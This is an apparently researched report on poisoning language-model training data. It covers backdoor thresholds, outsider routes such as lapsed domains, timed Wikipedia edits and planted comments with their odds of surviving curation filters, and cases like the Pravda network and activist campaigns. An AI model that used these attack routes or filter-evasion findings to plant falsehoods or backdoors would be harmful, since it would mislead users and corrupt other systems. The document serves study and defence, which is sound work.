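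### Damage to general quality

The share of bad data does matter for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text as the poison rate rises. If a fraction ε of the training data is poison, training minimises a mixture of two losses:

*L* = (1 − ε) *L*<sub>clean</sub> + ε *L*<sub>poison</sub>

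Imagine a model with one parameter, θ, and set θ = 0 where the clean loss is lowest. Close to that point, the clean loss looks like the bottom of a bowl and rises by ½*h*θ², where *h* measures how steep the bowl is. The poison loss is generally not at its lowest there. It has some slope *g*, so near zero it changes by about *g*θ. For small ε, the mixture is lowest at

θ ≈ −ε*g* / *h*

The parameter therefore moves by a distance proportional to ε. Putting this value back into ½*h*θ² gives the damage to clean predictions:

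ε²*g*² / (2*h*)

Ten times less poison does 100 times less damage, because the loss on clean data is nearly flat around its minimum and a small shift in the model's parameters barely raises it. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of parameters, provided that the losses on clean and poisoned data are both smooth and training has reached a proper minimum of the clean loss.

Real models departed from this prediction. The team trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters with various amounts of gibberish or French translations, and compared each with a clean model of the same design and training schedule. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text was close to *C*ε<sup>*a*</sup>, where *C* is a constant and *a* was not a whole number. Both changed with model size and training length. An exponent below 2 means that small amounts of poison do more harm, relative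 to large ones, than the bowl predicts. If *a* were 1.5, for example, using a tenth of the poison would reduce the damage by a factor of about 32 instead of 100.

They propose that the cause is unfinished training. Some combinations of parameters affect the loss so little that training adjusts them very slowly and stops long before they settle. The loss is almost flat in these directions, so even a little poison can move the parameters a long way. The team derives a fractional exponent from this idea, but only under assumptions about real models that they have not fully checked. They also warn that the law may change at very low poison rates.

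A fall in general quality is a poor warning sign of targeted poison. Suppose, generously, that damage were proportional to the poison rate and that 10% poison doubled a model's perplexity. At 0.00016%, the rate at which 250 documents planted a backdoor in the largest models in the gibberish experiment, perplexity would rise by 0.0016%. Two clean training runs that start from different random numbers would probably differ by more than that. The backdoor can still work almost every time the trigger appears, but tests on clean text won't reveal it because that text doesn't contain the trigger. A developer who watches for a drop in quality would notice a large amount of junk text but could easily miss a few hundred targeted documents.

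### The gap to frontier models

None of these teams poisoned a model close to the frontier. The largest model in the gibberish study was trained on 260 billion tokens, and DeepSeek's larger model on about 127 times as many. In that larger training set, 420,000 poisoned tokens would be about one in 79 million. The number of poisoned documents needed barely changed when the amount of clean data increased 20-fold, so the attack is unlikely to stop working suddenly just beyond the tested range. But Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern continues, or whether it holds for more complex behaviour such as writing insecure code.

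It is even less clear what would survive the rest of a frontier model's training. Hu and colleagues expect large models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they base this on three sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters. They also left out midtraining and don't know how poison would fare there. The results on company preferences suggest instead that planted opinions fade as models grow, but those models were even smaller.

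Nobody in these studies also planted a plausible false claim, like the wrong dose of the imaginary drug, in a few hundred varied pages and then tested a large model after full post-training. This is the case that matters most to someone who relies on a model for facts. We can't tell from the backdoor results what would happen, because the correct dose would normally appear in the training data too.

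## Can an outsider get false text into a training set?

In the experiments described so far, the researchers put poisoned data directly into the training set. An outsider can only publish something and hope that a developer collects it. Anthropic warns that anyone can put text online that might end up in a model's training data. However, curation discards most web text before training begins.

### Lapsed domains and timed edits

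For years, most papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues checked whether an outsider could. They found weaknesses in how publishers distributed large image collections and how Wikipedia released its text.

Many collections of captioned images are too large to distribute, or would raise copyright or privacy problems. The publisher instead releases a list of captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures from the original sites. If a domain's owner stops paying for it and the domain lapses, anyone who buys it controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that domains holding 0.01% of the LAION-400M collection, or about 40,000 pictures, would have cost at most $60 a year. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000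 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures, because some domains had lapsed during the year or so its makers spent collecting the addresses.

The team bought several lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests without serving any pictures. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way, and found none.

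The owner of a lapsed domain could replace a picture but not its caption, so they could not have put a false sentence into a language model's training data. But replacing pictures was enough to mislead a model that matches pictures with words. The team replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M for each of ten wrong labels they wanted to plant. The model trained on that copy gave the chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of cases.

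An outsider could get false text into a training set through Wikipedia. Its rules forbid automated collection from the live site, so developers use the snapshots that its parent organisation, Wikimedia, publishes on a regular schedule. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before they do keeps the false version permanently. Carlini and colleagues used public records to study how closely an outsider could predict when Wikimedia would copy an article, and how long editors took to undo bad edits. They estimated that well-timed edits could have got into the snapshots of 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

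Publishers have fixed some of this. Six of the image datasets now include a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. The team also added an optional hash check to the most popular download program. But a hash changes even when a website only resizes a picture. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Strict checking would therefore discard most of the usable pictures, and LAION, the group behind several of the datasets, made its hashes optional. LAION (2024) released an updated collection, Re-LAION-5B, as links to images.

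For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that trusted editors' corrections could be included before publication. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Wikimedia (2026) has since cut its snapshots from two a month to one, which halves an attacker's opportunities, but its public notes on the change mention neither remedy. Its newer files also carry hashes, according to Wikimedia's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). Users can check the hashes to confirm that a file arrived intact, but not to detect a false sentence that was already in an article when Wikimedia copied it.

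### The odds for a public comment

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's pretraining data. Most of the rest are ordinary web pages, and an outsider can't know which of them a developer will keep. Graf and colleagues, who also ran the experiments on company preferences, devised a method called HalfLife to estimate the odds. They applied it to comments, which let strangers add text to pages they don't own. The chance that a planted comment ends up in the training data is a product of three probabilities:

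P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page survives curation)

Each probability covers only the pages that passed the step before it.

**The page accepts comments.** The team found comment sections on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages it scanned from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl.

**The text usually survives extraction.** Extraction turns a page's code into plain text and drops menus, footers and other clutter. The researchers used stored copies of pages, not live websites. They replaced the existing comments with their own short questions and answers, then ran an extraction program that the Olmo 3 team had used. The planted text remained in 71.9% of cases.

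The team then put the pages through Olmo 3's curation filters. Rules on things like length, repetition and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of the pages. A language filter kept 40.4% of those, because many were not in English, and a program that scores quality kept 47.1% of the rest, so about 5.5% of the pages passed all three. Removing duplicates made no difference.

Multiplying the shares (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the measured shares multiply to the lower figure. In their experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor with 250 poisoned documents. To get that many into the training data, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages.

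| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages tried | | 190,000 |
| Page accepts comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 4,645 |
| Page passes the rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 1,338 |
| Page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 255 |

### How hard is that really?

The attacker would post only about 6,500 comments, far fewer than the figure of 190,000 suggests, because most of the loss comes from pages that have no comment section.

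Other details of the estimate make the attack look easier than it is. Graf and colleagues counted every page with a comment section as open to the attacker, but in a larger scan only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages, or 23%, accepted comments from people without an account. If those pages pass the filters as often as the others do, an attacker who used only them would have to look through about 820,000 pages to find enough. Some sites also block or delete spam in ways that a stored copy of the page doesn't show. And because the sample came from pages that Common Crawl had already visited, the estimate doesn't account for the chance that the crawler comes back while the comment is still up.

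The target of 250 is the least certain part of this estimate. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, whereas each poisoned document in the gibberish experiments held about 1,680. Matching that amount of text would take about 8,400 included comments, which at the same odds means posting more than 200,000. Nobody knows whether a backdoor depends more on the number of documents or the number of tokens, so the true requirement could be anywhere from 250 to 8,400 included comments. It would probably be higher still for a false claim about a well-covered subject.

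A well-organised spam operation might be able to post even 200,000 comments, but website owners would notice that many much more easily than a few hundred.

### Why the filters let it through

The filters score whole pages, and a 38-word comment is a small part of most pages. Curation kept 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. In one of their tests, a page with a comment saying that gravity does not exist in Australia easily passed the quality filter. They also had a model reword comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. Whether a comment gets through seems to depend much more on the surrounding page than on the comment's wording.

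Text that is faulty throughout can also pass a quality filter. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested material from Poison Fountain, a campaign that supplies website owners with faulty computer code to feed to AI companies' crawlers (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). The quality filter of DCLM, another open training dataset, rated 42.6% of this material good enough to keep, compared with only 11.2% of real English web pages. This is probably because so much of the real web is sales copy, lists and fragments, which score lower on such a filter than tidy text with mistakes in it.

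*Anti-AI in the Wild* also compared poisoned texts from three earlier attack studies with clean versions of the same texts. The survival rates of the two versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned version survived more often. In one set of product reviews, a rare trigger word lowered the survival rate by 3.4 points. That entire drop came from a filter that removes improbable text, which the published curation pipelines don't include.

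### Advertisements and rewriting

Graf and colleagues found that automated advertising doesn't work as a way to get text into a training set, even though a single payment can place an advertiser's words on thousands of sites. A page's own code contains only an empty slot for the advertisement, which the visitor's browser fills when the page opens, and Common Crawl saves the page before that happens. The team found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots from archived pages.

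Some crawlers run a page's code first, so the team also loaded 10,000 pages that way. Most ad slots then filled, but about three quarters of them held a sealed frame from another site, whose contents don't appear in the page's text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but advertisers wrote none of it. The text was either stray computer code or links that Google generates when no advertisement fills the slot. The test did not cover sponsored articles, which a site owner publishes as part of the page.

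Some developers have a model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which removes some kinds of poison more fully than others. Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed the filters, added four kinds of poison, and had a small OpenAI model paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters after a trigger survived on 1.2% of the pages, and instructions to repeat earlier text on 1.0%. When the poison was a harmful answer following a trigger, the answer survived on 70% of pages but the trigger on only 6.7%, so in most cases nothing was left to set off the backdoor.

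Claims that one company was better than another survived rewriting on 65.3% of the pages. The model's task was to preserve the meaning, and a good paraphrase of "the highest safe daily dose is 80 mg" still gives the dose as 80 mg. Rewriting may even help such a claim last. Nearly half of the surviving claims had changed from question-and-answer form to ordinary prose, and in Hu and colleagues' experiments with harmful commands, prose survived post-training far better than sample conversations did.

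So rewriting offers good protection against the gibberish backdoor, which needs few documents, and little against a plausible falsehood, which probably needs many more.

### From one open pipeline to the large laboratories

The team was right to be cautious about posting on live websites, but its estimate therefore remains untested in the real world. Some evidence supports the early part of the route. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found 9,676 Common Crawl pages that contained instructions aimed at AI systems, many of which stayed online for a long time. They were less common on the most popular sites. Although these are prompt injections rather than poison, they show that text written to manipulate AI reaches the archive that many developers start from. How much of it survives curation is unknown.

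The 5.5% figure for curation comes from one set of filters, which the Olmo 3 team published. Large laboratories may crawl different pages at different times, remove comments, or filter more strictly. If a laboratory kept only 0.5% of the pages with planted comments, the 190,000 attempts would rise to about two million. A laboratory could also keep more than Olmo 3 does, particularly if it needs more text. An open model is easier to attack because anyone can run its filters and see what they reject. Graf and colleagues suspect that languages with less text online are easier to poison, which fits what Carlini and colleagues found for most of the smaller Wikipedias.

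Graf and colleagues propose several remedies but did not test them. Developers could remove comments during extraction or filter them separately from the rest of the page. They could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. All of these measures would lose some good data, since comments often contain corrections and useful answers, and most new comments are genuine.

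Website owners could require accounts, limit how fast people post, and look for repetitive comments. WordPress, a popular program for running websites, was used on 85% of the pages with comments, so changing it could protect a large part of the web. But these measures wouldn't stop an attacker from publishing false claims on their own website.

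## Has this happened to AI systems that people use?

Commercial chatbots have repeated planted falsehoods several times since 2024, but it is much less clear whether any of these falsehoods came from training. Many chatbots now search the web, so a false answer may repeat a page the system has just fetched. A user would see much the same answer either way, but a fetched page is far easier to deal with than something a model has learned.

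### Telling a learned falsehood from a fetched one

One way to find out whether an AI system learned a false claim in training or fetched it from the web is to ask the same question several times with web search off, and then with it on. If the claim appears only with search on, and the cited pages contain it, the system probably fetched it. If the claim also appears with search off, the model has either learned it or guessed it. Invented details help to tell which, because a model might guess that an unfamiliar disease is "rare" but is very unlikely to guess the name of a made-up researcher.

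The other way is to compare the date a claim was first published with the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The model can't have learned a claim in training if nobody had published it by then. Developers usually release a model months after its cutoff. According to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), GPT-5.5 came out on April 23, 2026 with a cutoff of December 1, 2025, and Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with a cutoff in January. So a falsehood that appears in answers within days of being published almost certainly came from search.

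| First publication of the falsehood | Repeated with search off? | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | No | Search |
| After the cutoff | Yes | A guess, or a wrong cutoff date |
| Before the cutoff | No | Search, though the model may also have learned it |
| Before the cutoff | Yes, with invented details | Training |

In one well-known case, chatbots repeated a web page's claims too soon to have learned them in training. In 2026 a journalist spent 20 minutes writing a page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app and other chatbots were repeating the ranking. The security writer Bruce Schneier presented this as training data poisoning in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, but nobody trains and releases a model in a day.

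Neither comparison is foolproof. Durner complains in *Grounding ChatGPT etc by disabling Web Search* that the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot give users no way to turn search off. Leaving search on doesn't guarantee that an answer came from the web, either. The Decoder reports on a study of eleven models in which search agents relied heavily on what they had learned in training. Cutoff dates can also mislead. Anthropic publishes two for each model, one for all its training data and an earlier one for the period its knowledge covers well, and the cutoff a model gives for itself is unreliable.

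### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in a language model. In early 2024 she and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which too much blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. They published two blog posts about it, the first in mid-March. They then published two preprints, which are papers posted online without peer review, on April 26 and May 6.

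The team made the papers easy to recognise as fakes. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser" and that his university does not exist. The text stated that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

Chris Stokel-Walker told the story in *Nature* in April 2026. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats his examples, all from April 2024:

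- Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition".
- Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it.
- OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it.

Some of these answers are weaker evidence because the question named the disease, and a model asked about "bixonimania" may assume that it exists and make something up. But other answers gave the name in response to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light, and a model could hardly have guessed it.

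The dates suggest that the chatbots found the blog posts through web search rather than training. Any chatbot in use in April 2024 is very unlikely to have been trained on a blog post from mid-March. Most of April had passed before the first preprint appeared, so the blog posts alone may have been enough. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how text gets into training data through Common Crawl, but she told Scientific American that she noticed "immediately" that the systems had picked up her posts, which is much too fast for training.

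Later answers are harder to explain. Both magazines say that ChatGPT could still suggest the disease in 2025, when a newer model might have learned about it in training. According to Osmanovic Thunström, the chatbot would first suggest conjunctivitis and allergies, and would suggest bixonimania only after the user had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen. Neither magazine reports a comparison with search turned off, so these answers could have come from training, search or both.

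Some human readers also missed the hoax. Three dermatologists in India cited one of the preprints in a peer-reviewed article in the journal *Cureus*. According to Osmanovic Thunström, the article described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which made the disease look more credible to chatbots. The journal retracted the article on March 30, 2026. Its notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), cites as the reason three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and says that the authors disagree with the decision. The newsletter aicentral says that an inquiry from *Nature* prompted the retraction. The preprint server had removed both papers by the time Tangermann covered the story that April in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*.

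Several chatbots began giving correct answers after the *Nature* report. This again suggests that they were searching the web, since a system that fetches pages will find the debunking as easily as the hoax. The experiment can't be repeated now, because newer models will have been trained on many pages that describe the disease as fake.

Bixonimania was also about the easiest target possible, because nobody had used the word before and no correct pages existed to compete with the false ones. The experiment shows that a few pages can supply the answer to a question nobody else has written about, but it gives little evidence about whether they could change an AI system's answer about a drug dose that hundreds of reliable pages state correctly.

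### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. The Daily Declaration (2025) cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that the network publishes more than 10,000 articles a day. Many researchers suspect that these articles are meant for AI models more than for people, a tactic they call "LLM grooming". Some evidence of this intent comes from a Moscow conference in January 2025, where the propagandist John Mark Dougan told Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

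NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, quoted Dougan in a March 2025 report, part of which the AI Incident Database reproduces. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network and found that they repeated the claims 33% of the time. It said that the articles had become part of the "outputs" of Western AI systems, which could have happened through training or search. Less careful news coverage, such as Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), said that the articles had reached the chatbots' training data, but a test of answers can't establish that.

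A few weeks later, Alyukov and colleagues got a very different result, published in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). On April 22, 2025, they asked each of four chatbots 13 questions in four separate sessions from Manchester and four from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
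|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Grok, Claude, Meta AI, Le Chat, Perplexity, Pi, You.com | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 |
| Claims tested | 15 false claims from the network | 13 questions: 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on obscure claims |
| Scoring | Full scheme not published | By hand: does the answer support the claim, and does it link to a Pravda site? |
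| Answers repeating the falsehood | 33% | 5% |

Alyukov and colleagues blame much of the difference on NewsGuard's method. They say that NewsGuard's questions were obscure and designed to get past safety filters, and that it counted some answers that mentioned a false claim only to warn about it.

The choice of questions probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Five of the 13 came from NewsGuard, and those five produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 bad answers were among them, the rate would be 13%, still far below 33%. The choice of chatbots may matter more. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 bad answers, while the other three chatbots together gave seven bad answers out of 312, or about 2%. NewsGuard tested six products that Alyukov and colleagues did not, and a few weak ones could have raised its average a lot. Timing may also have mattered. By late April, a chatbot searching for one of NewsGuard's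 claims could find coverage of NewsGuard's report.

The 5% figure is less reliable than one based on 416 independent answers would be. The answers came from only 13 questions, and apart from Gemini, the chatbots mostly gave the same verdict each time they were asked the same question. A different 13 questions might have given 2% or 15%.

The links came almost entirely from Copilot, which must have cited the network in nearly a third of its 104 answers. Only four of the 34 answers with links used them to support a false claim. About two thirds of the other 30 described the claim as unverified or connected it to known disinformation, but a third presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports", which could easily mislead a reader.

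### Grooming or gaps?

All 34 links came in response to NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones, and none in response to the three on widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, and that deliberate grooming has had little success. Lawfare describes a similar pattern, in which chatbots were correct about a well-documented Russian atrocity but had trouble with claims that few reliable outlets had covered. Its main example of such a claim is the Kremlin's story that Ukrainian officials spend Western aid on villas and yachts.

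The data void explanation fits the results well, but it doesn't rule out grooming. Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to produce Pravda links in answers to all kinds of questions. But planted text works best on subjects where there is little correct text, whether a model learns the planted text or fetches it. A network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many of these gaps. Some of its invented stories also create new gaps, because no reliable outlet had reason to write about them. The team acknowledges that someone may create a data void on purpose.

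Their results also don't show whether the false claims came from training or search. They used the chatbots' ordinary websites at default settings to see what the public would see. A link to a Pravda page suggests that the system had just fetched it, but an answer that repeats a false claim without a link could have drawn on either training or search.

The network can also reach chatbots through Wikipedia. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, a joint study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish group CheckFirst, found that some Wikipedia articles cited Pravda sites. A developer who blocks every Pravda address would still collect those articles.

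Other operations seem to have similar aims. According to the OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026), the Kremlin-linked Social Design Agency has created thousands of fake sites and copies of Wikipedia to influence search engines and chatbots. This entry is a machine-written summary that describes the agency's aims but doesn't measure its results.

### Activists who want to spoil AI

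Some people publish falsehoods for AI systems as a protest. The largest such group is the Reddit forum r/poisonai, which started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026). One of the forum's running jokes was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. In June a user added that Vance was 205 years old and had bitten Donald Trump, who had died of the infection on June 7.

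A website called WKNA49 then published the story as news. The search engine DuckDuckGo has a feature called Search Assist that writes short answers above the results, and it began giving users the answer that Trump had died of rabies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and corrected the answer.

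This was a failure of search. DuckDuckGo explains in its help pages that Search Assist scans the web and writes an answer from what it finds. The story was less than three weeks old when Dellinger (2026) reported the mistake on June 25 in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*. DuckDuckGo uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral instead of building its own, and none of them needed to have learned anything about rabies to make this mistake.

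Even so, OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) attributes the answer partly to poisoned training. This entry, which is also machine-written, shows how easily a mistaken explanation can enter the public record of AI incidents. A count of data poisoning cases based on such records would include this one.

The forum's best-known success is one false answer in one search engine, which the company fixed after journalists asked about it. The campaign may also have put false text into future training data, but none of these reports shows any effect on a model. Developers can exclude an openly labelled forum by name, although that would not have caught the WKNA49 article. Reddit told Gray that its recent improvements had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments, but did not say how many involved AI poisoning.

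Poison Fountain, the campaign that supplies faulty code for crawlers, directly targets AI training. Its website says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and its organisers reportedly work for large American AI companies. When Futurism covered the launch in January 2026, nobody knew how many sites would take part or whether developers would filter the code out. The filter tests in *Anti-AI in the Wild* suggest that some of the code could get past filters, but they don't suggest that it has made any model worse at programming.

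TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that data poisoning campaigns may harm systems other than the chatbots they target. The companies behind the big chatbots clean their data carefully, whereas hospitals, banks and government agencies often use systems trained on narrower data with fewer checks. This is plausible, but the article gives no example of it.

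Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, told Gray that the activists are doing much the same thing as companies that tailor their web pages so chatbots mention their products. If he is right, most text that people write to influence AI systems is probably advertising.

### Looking for planted text in the training data

Researchers can sometimes look for planted text directly. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab searched Common Crawl for articles from the English-language Pravda site. The archive held only 37 in November 2024, but about 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share of the roughly two billion pages in each release. But if Olmo 3's filters kept these articles at the same rate as the English-language pages in Graf and colleagues' experiment, around 5,000 would remain.

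DFRLab says that such a concentration "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, and cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model. But those documents were used to plant a backdoor, whereas articles about the war in Ukraine compete with a great deal of other reporting. This skew is more likely on obscure claims and in languages with less text online.

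DFRLab tested whether propaganda had got past a developer's filters, using Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta that has had no post-training. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued with the rest. This works better on a base model than on a chatbot, because post-training makes memorised text harder to extract.

The model's training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles, so DFRLab couldn't test the model on the network's articles. DFRLab instead used a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the article almost word for word. It did the same with a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War.

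This is good evidence that state propaganda has entered the training data of a widely used model, but it doesn't show poisoning, because RT published the article for human readers. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023, which probably explains why the model could reproduce it so well. A model that can reproduce an article won't necessarily repeat its claims when somebody asks about the laboratories, and DFRLab did not test whether this one does.

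A failure to recite is even harder to interpret. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model reproduced none of the text that DFRLab tried. DFRLab takes this as a sign that pages in the archive don't always reach the training data. That may be right, but Meta could also have trained on these pages without this method detecting it, because models rarely memorise a page that appears only once or twice in their training data. The clearest failures involved Glassbridge, a Chinese operation. Many of its pages load their text with a program that Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archive had stored empty pages.

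When a developer publishes its training data, researchers can examine it directly instead of relying on what a model recites. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimates that Dolma, an open dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, contains about 46,000 documents that support a link between vaccines and autism. That is more than the number of English-language Pravda articles that DFRLab found in Common Crawl, and the documents probably got there without a campaign aimed at AI. Dolma has only about 330 documents that support magnet therapy for arthritis, but the study puts the supporting share at 66%. A model could learn a false belief about magnets even if nobody tried to plant one.

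The developers of the leading commercial models don't publish their training data or release the models in a form that outsiders can test this way. So although outsiders can show that a false page sits in a public archive, or that a chatbot fetched it, they can't trace a commercial model's false belief back to a planted document. The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that poisoning is rare, since backdoors and planted claims are hard to notice.

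## Why can't an organisation that uses a frontier model check its training data?

An organisation that uses a frontier model usually sends it questions over the internet and gets answers. The organisation doesn't have the model's parameters or training data, so it can't search the data for planted text. Even if it obtained the data, it would need evidence that the developer had trained the model on that data and nothing else.

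### What developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a regular survey of what AI companies disclose, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure about their flagship models. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

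The companies disclosed least about their training data. Five of the 100 points cover its properties: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether any outside party has direct access to it, and whether someone else could rebuild it from the description. Companies earned 15% of these points on average, and eight of the 13 earned none. They averaged 31% on the points about how they acquired their data. The table shows nine of the companies.

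| Company | How it acquired the data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |

The average for all 100 points was 58 in 2024, but the fall since then doesn't show how much more secretive companies became, because Wan and colleagues made many of the criteria stricter and kept only nine unchanged. Companies did cooperate less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

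An organisation could learn little about poisoning even from a perfect score. Most of the criteria on data sources require only the five largest of each kind, so a company can earn the points without naming smaller sources.

Developers also publish system cards or model cards, which describe a new model and its test results. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) found that developers tended to make "general and unverifiable claims" about training data in these documents. Two years later, Wan and colleagues found that such documents generally left out even essential facts about the model itself.

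Developers have several reasons for disclosing so little about their training data. Wan and colleagues point to copyright suits, in which a list of sources could help the other side. Anthropic settled one such suit for $1.5 billion. Companies also regard their choice of data as a trade secret. Publishing a dataset collected from the web would expose the personal information in it, and a detailed list of sources would show an attacker where to plant poisoned text.

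A company can be open despite these reasons, as IBM's score shows. But IBM put the total cost of one of its models at about $10 million, so it probably had less to lose to competitors than a company at the frontier.

### What the law requires

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a summary of the data used to train any generative AI system released since the start of 2022 and offered to the public in the state. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the law's list of twelve topics that a summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the developer cleaned the data and why.

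The law requires only a "high-level summary", and the large developers have provided no more than that. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems together in fewer than 300 words. It lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, amounting to "trillions of tokens", but names no datasets. OpenAI says only that it cleans the data using "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes Anthropic's summary as similarly broad.

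xAI objects even to this level of disclosure. It sued to block the law, calling it a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information, but allowed that further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of limited use for important decisions. The newsletter Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that an appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later. The law remains in force in the meantime.

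Some user organisations may have to write their own summaries. The law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that AB 2013 may cover companies that materially modify someone else's model. A hospital group that fine-tunes a commercial model and offers the resulting chatbot to the public could be one. It could describe its own data but would know almost nothing about the supplier's. xAI asked the court whether developers must make disclosures for systems they license from others, but Bernal didn't settle the question because xAI had not shown that it licensed any.

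The European Union's AI Act has a similar but more demanding rule. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data that follows a European Commission template. Under the template, they name the large public datasets they used and the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content collected. Small companies can list fewer domains.

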